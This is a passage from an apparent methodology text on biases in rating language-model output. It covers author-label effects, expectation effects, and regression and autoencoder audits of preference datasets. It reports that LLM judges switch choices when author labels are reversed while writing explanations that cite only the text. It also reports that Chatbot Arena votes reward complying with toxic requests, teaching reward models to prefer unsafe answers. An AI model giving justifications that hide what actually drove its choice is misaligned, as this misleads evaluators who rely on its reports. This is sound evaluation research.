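The human participants made choices without giving reasons, but the LLM judges wrote a short explanation after each choice. These explanations show how easily a judge can describe its response to a label as a response to the text. In a larger experiment with 14 models as both writers and judges, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with reversed ones.

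One pair concerned a version of the story in Cockney dialect. With correct labels, GPT-4o mini chose Queneau's text and described its phonetic spellings as "vibrant and lively". With the labels reversed, it rejected the same text as "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow".

The judges changed their choice in 32.5% of the pairs. After two researchers had tried out a coding scheme on a sample of the explanations, Haverals and Martin had three language models code them. When judges discussed formal rules in both explanations, they switched which text the argument favoured 30.1% of the time. For clarity, they switched 9.0% of the time. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the switches favoured the text with the human label.

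The judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations are justifications, not a record of how they decided. At least one argument switched in 96% of pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1% of pairs where it stayed the same. These results don't show that people's reasons would change in the same way, although the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment also gave confident accounts of their ratings that the experiment contradicted. Either way, a written reason that mentions only the text is not evidence that the label had no influence.

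### Expectations set before use

Raters can also learn about a model's reputation before they see any of its output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 online workers one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first read a page describing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they would use, a third read a page that oversold it, for example by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5, and the rest read a page that undersold it. Everyone then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

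Before they started, people rated the model on two questionnaires.

| Rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.25 points for usefulness (p = 0.029) and 0.67 for intelligence (p = 0.0009). Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They compared three pairs of groups on two questionnaires, which makes six tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0083. Only the gap in intelligence meets that threshold.

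The paper's account of the session puts these questionnaires before the page that described the model, in which case the page could not have caused the gaps. Elsewhere, the paper treats the gaps as a response to the page. The account of the session is probably a slip, because randomly formed groups would very rarely differ as much as these did on intelligence, but the interpretation of the gaps depends on which came first.

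After the three tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed without closing, but they don't report the size of the remaining gap or a test of whether it differs from zero. Two thirds of the oversold group had used the weakest model in its family, and two thirds of the undersold group had used the strongest, so reactions to the models themselves would also have narrowed the gap. The study paired every description with every model equally often, so comparing ratings by description would have avoided this problem. A regression that holds the actual model constant shows that ratings fell further the more the page had oversold the model, but it doesn't measure the remaining gap.

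### What moved people's impressions

Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations the change in rating rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
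| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither coefficient for quality differs significantly from zero. The other four have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after correction for six tests. The quality of the work depended on which model people actually had, and what the page had told them had no significant effect on it, so the oversold group's higher opinion did not lead to better results that would justify it.

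The finding has two weaknesses. First, people said after each task whether the model had met their expectations, then rated the model again at the end of the same session. Someone who had enjoyed the session might answer both questions favourably, so the link between them could be a halo effect rather than evidence that met expectations raised the rating. Second, the measure of quality is noisy, which pulls its coefficient towards zero. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters (who agreed no better with one another). With 162 people, each coefficient also has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the data are consistent with either a modest effect of quality on ratings or no effect.

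### Do the results apply to public leaderboards?

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, which they think reflect how expectations are managed at least as much as they reflect the model. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because it used a questionnaire to measure people's impressions of one model whose supposed name they knew, and it collected no votes between two answers.

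If visitors to Compar:IA and Chatbot Arena don't know which model wrote which answer, a model's reputation can't affect which answer they prefer. Their expectations of chatbots in general apply to both answers and cancel out in the comparison.

Reputation can still affect votes if voters recognize a model by its style, or if an answer mentions the company that made it. Morabito and colleagues point out that hiding a name works only when users cannot recover it from the output. As a rough illustration, if a favoured name moved a voter's choice by 7 points, as the human label did in the style experiment, and one voter in five recognized the models, the overall shift would be 1.4 points. This is much smaller than "at least as much as the model", but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

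An operator could check this by asking some voters, after they vote, to guess which models they had compared. If the guesses are no better than chance, reputation can have little effect on the votes. If many are right, the operator can see whether a model does better among voters who identified it, although this may also happen because good answers are easier to recognize. The study applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users see the model's name throughout.

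### Other experiments with AI-authorship labels

The largest body of evidence on creative writing shows an effect in the same direction as the one Haverals and Martin found. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people. Participants gave lower ratings when they believed that a model had written a text or helped to write it. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, gives the average drop as 6.2% in its summary, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

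A smaller experiment is compatible both with the 6.2% penalty that Raj and colleagues found and with no penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had a model write two short stories and told readers that the author was a human writer or an AI system, or did not name an author. Ratings from 254 people did not differ reliably. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The 0.20-point difference between the two labels has a margin of error of about 0.44, so the true difference could be zero or the 0.29 points that a 6.2% drop from 4.72 would produce.

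The label did change what readers believed about the writing. They guessed that the human had spent 148 minutes on the story and the AI 6 (geometric means, which limit the pull of extreme guesses). Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, whatever the label, although they may have guessed longer because they enjoyed it. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while people who liked AI showed no such difference. Averaging over both groups can therefore hide a strong effect in one of them.

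Labels made less difference to informative texts. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy. A model generated every message, but each was credited to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. The label had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be or whether they would share it. On a 100-point scale, people who saw the AI label changed their minds by 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. However, both labels contained the word "expert", which may have made up for any distrust of AI, and the researchers had corrected factual errors by hand. *Perceptions of AI‐generated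 informational texts and effects of the source* also found no significant differences on five ratings, including trustworthiness, between readers who saw an AI label and readers who saw no source.

One experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) asked 366 people in 11 countries, mostly with advanced degrees, to rate blog posts about research. They varied both the actual author and the author readers were told about. Readers rated the AI-written posts slightly lower, but telling them about the AI raised ratings enough to roughly cancel the difference. Both results are weak, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which readers got the disclosure. The disclosure also said that researchers had reviewed the post and took full responsibility for it, which may have reassured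 readers more than the mention of AI put them off.

Newer LLM judges appear to distinguish between kinds of AI involvement. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), models reviewed research papers with statements about AI use. A statement that AI had helped with the writing, code or research did not significantly change their ratings, but every model gave a lower rating when the statement named an AI as the author.

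### Checking that raters noticed the label

An author label can't affect raters who don't read it, so a null result means little unless the study checks that they did. Todasco and Cesare asked readers to recall who they had been told wrote the story. Of the 300 readers, 43 could not recall this correctly, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

Leaving people out after random assignment can create differences between the groups. Readers of one story with the human label failed the check 27% of the time, compared with 12% elsewhere. If the careless readers in that group were also harsher or kinder than average, removing them changes the group's mean rating. Gallegos and colleagues handled this better by reporting results with and without the excluded people. When they dropped 57 people who did not believe the human label and 29 who did not believe the AI label, the AI label's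 disadvantage grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, just short of significance. The analysis of everyone estimates the effect of showing the label, including on people who ignore or doubt it. The filtered analysis comes closer to the effect on people who believe the label, but dropping people may have made the groups differ in other ways.

### What to hide, and when the source counts

If raters are supposed to judge the text, they should not see the author's name, employer or reputation; the model's name, price or leaderboard rank; or other judges' scores. They also should not be told whether a person or a machine wrote the text. When Morabito and colleagues had human raters check GPT-5's scores, they hid the model, the description that the participant had read and the scores that GPT-5 had given. A text can still reveal its source through a signature or a phrase such as "as a language model", so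 researchers should find and remove these from every text in the same way. Asking raters at the end to guess the source shows how well the concealment worked.

Sometimes the source is a legitimate part of the judgment. A patient who reads that two medicines are safe together usually can't check the claim, and can reasonably trust it more from a pharmacist than from an anonymous post. Hiding the author therefore removes relevant evidence when raters are judging how far a reader should rely on the advice. If they are judging whether the advice is correct, the evaluator should hide the author and find raters who can check it. Authorship is also part of what readers judge in a memoir, because a memoir has to describe a life its author actually lived.

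A test should also show the source when its purpose is to predict how the public will react to a labelled text. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. For a law requiring labels on AI-generated text, Gallegos and colleagues recommend comparing the AI label with no label, because human writing would normally appear without one. A publisher choosing between a human writer and a disclosed AI needs to compare a text from each, correctly labelled. The label's effect should count in that comparison, but the publisher will also want other readers to rate unlabelled copies, to learn how much of the difference better writing could remove.

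## Finding unknown factors in ratings already collected

Experiments with edited texts or swapped labels test factors that somebody already suspects. To find others, evaluators can search thousands of finished comparisons for properties that winning texts tend to share. The search needs no new raters and can cover dozens of properties at once. It finds only associations, so evaluators should still run an experiment before treating a factor as a cause.

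### Regressing choices on differences

When the analyst can name the properties, an ordinary regression will do. Suppose raters have chosen between pairs of answers, and she wonders about length and citations. She measures both features in every answer, subtracts B's value from A's, and fits

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = \alpha + \beta_1 \Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_2 \Delta_{\text{citations}}$$

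The left side is the log-odds that A wins. The constant $\alpha$ absorbs any habit of favouring the text in the first position, and each $\beta$ is the change in the log-odds when the corresponding difference grows by one unit. The regression uses differences because raters compared the two texts with each other, so whether a 400-word answer counts as long depends on the length of the other answer.

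Log-odds are hard to interpret, so analysts usually report a marginal effect, which is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the other measured features stay fixed. They average because the same coefficient changes the chance more in a close contest than in a lopsided one. With a coefficient of 0.2, one extra unit of the feature raises a 50% chance to 55%, but a 90% chance only to 91.7%.

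### Citations in answers to scientific questions

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to answers that cite sources. Its main dataset, SciArena, holds 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between answers from 23 language models. The two models in each pair worked from the same retrieved papers. A second dataset, ResearchQA, had only 169 usable comparisons.

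Besides length and the number of citations, they measured how widely an answer spread its citations over different sources, how old those sources were, and how much of its content the other answer lacked. In ResearchQA they had no dates but could count citations that did not match the reference list. The table gives the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when a difference grows by one standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

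| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Age of sources | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | no data |
| Mismatched citations | no data | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

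Hou and colleagues conclude that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them. Each coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the other held fixed. They define diversity as the entropy of the citations, $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites each of them twice. With diversity fixed, a higher count therefore largely means citing the same papers again, and the result doesn't show that researchers dislike references. Citing a new paper raises both features, so the two effects partly cancel.

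The evidence is stronger for the number of citations than for diversity. In SciArena, diversity has a p-value of 0.043, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five features. The diversity result is more believable, though, because the smaller dataset shows an effect in the same direction.

The same regression can audit LLM judges. When four open models judged the SciArena pairs, three favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation of length, although the researchers who rated the same pairs showed no significant preference for length. The fourth, Skywork-Critic, which was trained specifically to judge, showed no preference for length but penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, far more than people did.

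### Grouping by model, topic and rater

Length had no significant effect in SciArena but a very large one in ResearchQA. Different raters and questions may partly explain this, and so may differences in how the two regressions handle the models that wrote the answers.

A language model's general quality can confound the results. If the model that argues best also cites most widely, a regression that ignores which model wrote each answer will attribute its wins to the citations. For SciArena, Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that can include a separate adjustment for each group of observations. Theirs gave each language model its own baseline chance of winning, so general quality no longer inflated the coefficient for citations. When they ranked the 23 language models by these baselines, the order correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's leaderboard.

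The model should also let the effect vary by subject. Medical researchers might care more about citations than engineers do, and a dataset with mostly medical questions would then give a misleading average. Letting the effect vary also keeps the interval from being too narrow, because the 12,249 choices come from only 25 subjects and are not all independent evidence about researchers in general.

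In ResearchQA, every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression had no term for which model wrote each answer. If raters preferred one model's answers for their content, and that model also wrote longer answers, that preference would appear as an effect of length. The 21-point effect is therefore weak evidence that researchers reward length. The two columns are also in different units, since a standard deviation of length may be a different number of characters in each dataset.

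Neither regression had a term for the rater, so a few prolific raters with strong tastes could have influenced the results. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate coefficient for each frequent rater in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices among chatbot answers. On average, raters disliked continuous prose where a list was possible, with a coefficient of −0.37. But their coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature, and the model implies that 18% of raters preferred prose.

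### Searching for features nobody has named

Movva and colleagues designed their method mainly to find features that the analyst did not think to measure.

They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 here) that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtract B's list from A's to get a numerical description of how the answers differ. The result contains a lot of information, but no single number in it has a meaning a person could name.

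To make the differences readable, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a few recurring patterns, called features. The network has 32 features for a whole dataset and is limited to an average of about four per pair. With so few available, each feature has to capture a difference that occurs in many pairs, such as one answer having headings and the other none. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. The network isn't trained on the votes, so its features can't be fitted to explain them.

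To name each feature, the researchers give a language model, GPT-5, five pairs in which the feature is especially strong, and it describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model then checks the description on 300 other pairs by marking which answer fits it better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values is the description's fidelity, and the researchers discard any feature whose fidelity is not statistically significant. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed this test, depending on the dataset. That was about four times as many as when the researchers used principal components, an older way of condensing long lists of numbers, instead of the autoencoder.

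A description can pass this check and still be inaccurate. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, it can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. In votes from Chatbot Arena, for example, the feature described as refusing the user's request is active in 16% of pairs, but an answer explicitly refuses in only 8.8%. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values for the feature.

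The last step is to regress the votes on one feature at a time, holding the difference in word count fixed. Without that control, the results include several features that are mostly about length. The reported effect compares pairs in which A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does, so an effect of +19 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and its opponent 40.5%. Hou and colleagues use a different scale, reporting effects per standard deviation.

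### What a dataset can measure and what its raters express

Votes can reveal a preference for a quality only if the paired answers differ in that quality. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the votes can't show whether raters value politeness. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the answers vary, from those its raters express in their votes.

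Participants in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, for instance in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Researchers can therefore learn little about a taste for luxury from PRISM or about preferences in tone from Community Alignment, however many votes each collects.

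The features come from the answers alone, so an evaluator can look at them before paying anyone to vote. If no feature concerns confidence and she wants to know whether raters reward a confident tone, she can change how she generates the answers.

### Results from seven datasets

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some of the effects they found. HH-RLHF contains conversations Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. The Reddit data uses upvotes instead of ratings.

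| Dataset | Feature | Effect on winning (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
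| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The sustainability result shows why researchers need to read the underlying pairs of answers. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the published examples, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one answer recommends renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. Raters probably disliked this advice because it was irrelevant, but irrelevance isn't part of the feature's description. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to give lower scores to answers about sustainability, even when the user has asked about it.

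Each dataset has its own features, so a language model labelled 10,000 pairs from each dataset for a shared set of features to allow comparison. Several effects changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a factor found in one set of ratings will have the same effect in another, and a developer who combines datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

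These regressions control only for length, not for which model wrote each answer. If the models that used the most markdown in Chatbot Arena also gave the best answers, some of the 19 points are due to those models being better overall. Combining the discovered features with the kind of grouping that Hou and colleagues used would strengthen the analysis.

### How much the features explain

One check is whether the features predict votes. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that A's predicted chance of winning is higher in a comparison A won than in one B won. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 30% in HH-RLHF to 93% in Chatbot Arena.

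A list of differences that can be named thus predicts Arena votes almost as well as a reward model does. But even the reward model reached only 0.716 on those votes, so much of what decides an individual vote is still unexplained. It could be noise or something that neither method detects.

Another check used explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four most active features. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

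The comparison shows that the features often describe differences that people notice, but it is weaker evidence that those differences decided the vote. The model counted a match even when the rater and the feature pointed in opposite directions, and a feature could be active in a pair without affecting choices. Raters' own explanations are also uncertain evidence, as Nisbett and Wilson found.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

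Every pair has a value for every feature, so an analyst can trace an effect back to particular votes. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals in Chatbot Arena. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a sexual, violent or otherwise toxic request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied.

The researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned from the original votes to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

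They also recalculated the leaderboard with the reversed votes. The leaderboard uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Of 30 models, 16 had their scores change by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

These shifts show how much a ranking can depend on one factor, but their size also depends on the researchers' choice to reverse the votes that the audit found. Deleting those votes would probably have moved the scores less, because deletion only removes a loss, while reversal turns it into a win. Reversal also assumes that the refusal was the better answer in every pair. In one published example, a chatbot refused to write an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten her companions, and reasonable people could disagree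 about whether a chatbot should write that.

### Asking a language model why one text won

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start with feedback and try to recover a list of principles that would explain it. This reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides a model's feedback.

A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the human choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing A or B or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method keeps the principles that match more human choices than they contradict and apply to at least 10% of the pairs.

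To test the method, Findeis and colleagues built small datasets from known rules. One contained 30 pairs and followed three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The principles the method recovered often closely matched the rules. An evaluator can test any audit method the same way, by adding an artificial preference to a copy of her own data and checking whether the method finds it.

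To search real data, they generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. The principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57.1% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. The model was probably just picking the longer answer rather than judging whether it was padded, because it treated the principle as relevant to about 97% of the pairs, and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long answer. A preference for numbered lists was stronger, at 73.4% in the AlpacaEval dataset, but that figure comes from only about 80 pairs, and the test did not hold length fixed.

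Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features per dataset. With length controlled, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted votes, against 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and they missed both the markdown and the unsafe votes in Chatbot Arena. When a single regression included both lists, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other missed. The principles did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

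### Starting from a list of traits

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that can use principles generated in this way. Most of the paper's experiments instead use a fixed list of 40 traits, compiled by hand from earlier research and online discussion. A fixed list can't reveal a factor that nobody has thought of, but it makes datasets easier to compare.

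For each pair, a language model marks which answer shows more of a trait. The toolkit then compares these marks with the human choices and calculates

$$\text{strength} = (2 \times \text{agreement} - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

where agreement is the share of relevant pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of all pairs in which the answers differ on it. The table shows four traits from 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with the agreement worked out from the published figures.

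| Trait | Relevance | Agreement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Refuses to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |
| More offensive | 0.7% | 87% | 0.005 |

Formatting has the greatest strength because it differs in many pairs. Refusals affect the vote far more when they occur, since the refusing answer won only about one time in eight, but their strength is modest because they are rare. An evaluator who wants to know what shapes the overall ranking should look at strength, but one worried about a particular kind of harmful vote should look at agreement. The preference for offensive answers has a strength near zero, so an evaluator who sorted only by strength could miss it.

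The toolkit can also measure how a factor differs between groups of raters. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. Experts picked the more verbose answer in about 66% of relevant pairs, and non-experts in about 69%. Hiring experts seems to reduce this factor only slightly, although the experts may have had good reasons to prefer the longer answers.

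All these results depend on the language model that labels the traits. When Findeis and colleagues compared its choices with those of two human labellers (both co-authors), the model and the humans agreed in 95% of cases for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. Changing the labelling model can also change a finding. In a comparison of chatbots' styles, GPT-5.1 Chat was more casual than GPT-4o with a strength of only 0.03 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling, but 0.63 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An evaluator should therefore repeat the labelling with a model from another company and check a sample by hand before relying on any one trait.

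### Factors that these audits miss

An audit can't detect the effect of a feature that never varies, and it can miss a feature that does vary if that feature isn't on its list. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, the number of distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. The extra features didn't help predict votes better, so most of them probably matter little overall, but a rare one could still decide the votes in which it appears.

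Factors outside the text also go undetected. If raters could see the author's name, its influence will appear only as an advantage for that author's style. The question matters too, because a list suits a request for a packing list better than one for a condolence letter. Movva and colleagues used embeddings of the answers alone, after finding that adding the question hardly improved predictions on average, though it raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

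Factual correctness is the most serious omission. Two answers that give different dates for the same treaty have nearly identical embeddings, and the list of features will not show that one of them is wrong. This was one reason for removing questions with objectively correct answers. *Feedback Forensics* includes correctness among its traits, but the labelling model tends to label longer, better structured and more confident answers as more correct. Correctness may in fact go together with these properties, or the model may be responding to the same hidden factors as the human raters.

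Leaving correctness out also distorts the results for features that remain. Suppose a confident tone has a direct effect $\beta$ on the log-odds of winning, correctness has an effect $\kappa$, and correctness rises by $\delta$ for each unit of confidence. A regression without correctness will report approximately

$$\beta + \kappa\delta$$

as the effect of tone. If tone has no effect at all, but $\kappa$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.3, the regression will still report 0.3, enough to turn an even contest into a 57% chance of winning. If confident answers are wrong more often, $\delta$ is negative and the audit will understate how much raters are swayed by tone. An analyst who has experts check even a few hundred of the answers can add their marks to the regression and see how far the coefficient for tone moves.

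## Checking whether separate criteria are scored separately

Evaluators often try to separate accuracy from tone and other qualities by giving each its own line on the rating form. This works only if raters judge each quality separately. Suppose a form asks for scores on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and tone. A rater who likes an answer may base all five scores on that general impression, giving it 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 without checking any facts.

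The average of the five scores will look better supported than it is. If the scores all correlate with each other at 0.9, the adjustment for repeated judgments of the same pair gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1, so five scores carry little more information than one. The individual scores can also mislead a developer, who may respond to a low accuracy score by correcting facts when raters only disliked the tone.

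### Convergent and discriminant validity

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard check in 1959. Measures of the same quality should agree even when they come from different sources (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different qualities do (discriminant validity). For example, raters' accuracy scores should agree closely with a fact-checker's error counts and less closely with fluency scores.

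In an evaluation of text, two panels of raters can serve as the different sources. The correlation between their accuracy scores should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlation between one panel's accuracy scores and the other panel's fluency scores. It should also be higher than the correlation between accuracy and fluency within a single panel, which is a harder test because scores from the same people reflect the same impressions and habits.

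Meeting the easiest requirement is weak evidence of meeting the others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used three methods to measure six personality traits in language models simulating users. In 360 tests, the correlation between different methods' measurements of the same trait was significantly above zero 99% of the time. It was higher than the correlations between different traits in 79% of tests when the traits were measured by different methods, and in 71% when they were measured by the same method. Only 68% of tests met all three requirements.

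### Comparing one panel with two

Suppose a panel scores 100 answers for both fluency and accuracy, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.72. Two more panels score the same answers, one for fluency only and the other for accuracy only. Their scores correlate at 0.40.

The lower figure estimates how closely the two qualities, as people perceive them, are correlated in these answers. The gap of 0.32 must come from something that happens when the same people score both, most likely spillover from one criterion to the other.

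Rater severity can also create a gap. If different people rate different answers, a strict rater lowers both the fluency and accuracy scores of the answers she rates, so the two scores correlate even without spillover. The evaluator can prevent this by having everyone rate every answer. The panels should also be the same size, because averaging over more people reduces noise and raises correlations. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap here, because with 100 answers its standard error is about 0.10. With 30 answers, the standard error would be about 0.18 and the same gap would be inconclusive.

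Researchers can also use the extra panels to check convergent validity. Suppose the first panel's accuracy scores correlate at 0.60 with the accuracy-only panel's scores. That is weaker than their correlation of 0.72 with the first panel's own fluency scores.

Without separate panels, a correlation between criteria is hard to interpret. *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020) had annotators score sentences for fluency and adequacy (how well they expressed the intended content). The scores correlated at 0.68 in a pilot and 0.58 in the main survey, and the paper concludes that annotators could judge the two separately. That may be true, but noise also keeps correlations below 1. If both scores had recorded a single impression with a reliability of 0.58, they would also have correlated at 0.58.

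### Beliefs that every rater shares

Separate panels do not remove a belief that all raters hold. If everyone assumes that fluent text is accurate, the accuracy-only panel will give fluent answers higher scores too. Some or all of the 0.40 could come from this belief, and the gap of 0.32 would not show this.

To detect a shared belief, the evaluator needs texts whose accuracy she already knows. She can write a fluent and a clumsy version of each text, then add a factual error to a copy of each version. The invented scores below are average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

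| Version | Correct | One planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Clumsy | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Fluency raises the score of a correct text by 0.6 points although the facts are the same, so raters are using fluency as a sign of accuracy. The planted error costs a clumsy text a full point but a fluent one only 0.4, which suggests that raters also overlook more errors in fluent prose. (The mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were a test of the same kind, since they changed relevance but not factual accuracy.)

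Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a judge who gives every text a 4 is unaffected by fluency but also by errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged and to change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. The paper also shows that agreement with human votes is a weak substitute for this test. Predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. The voters may still have judged the content, since good answers may look different from bad ones, but a judge could match many of their votes without assessing content.

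### The many-facet Rasch model

In large projects, each person usually rates only some of the texts, on a form with many items. Simple correlations then mix differences between texts with differences between raters. The many-facet Rasch model introduced earlier separates them:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

As before, the left side is the log-odds of the next higher answer, such as "strongly agree" instead of "agree". The right side contains the text's level of the measured quality ($\theta_n$), how hard it is to score high on the item ($\delta_i$), the rater's severity ($\alpha_j$) and the threshold for moving up to answer $k$ ($\tau_k$).

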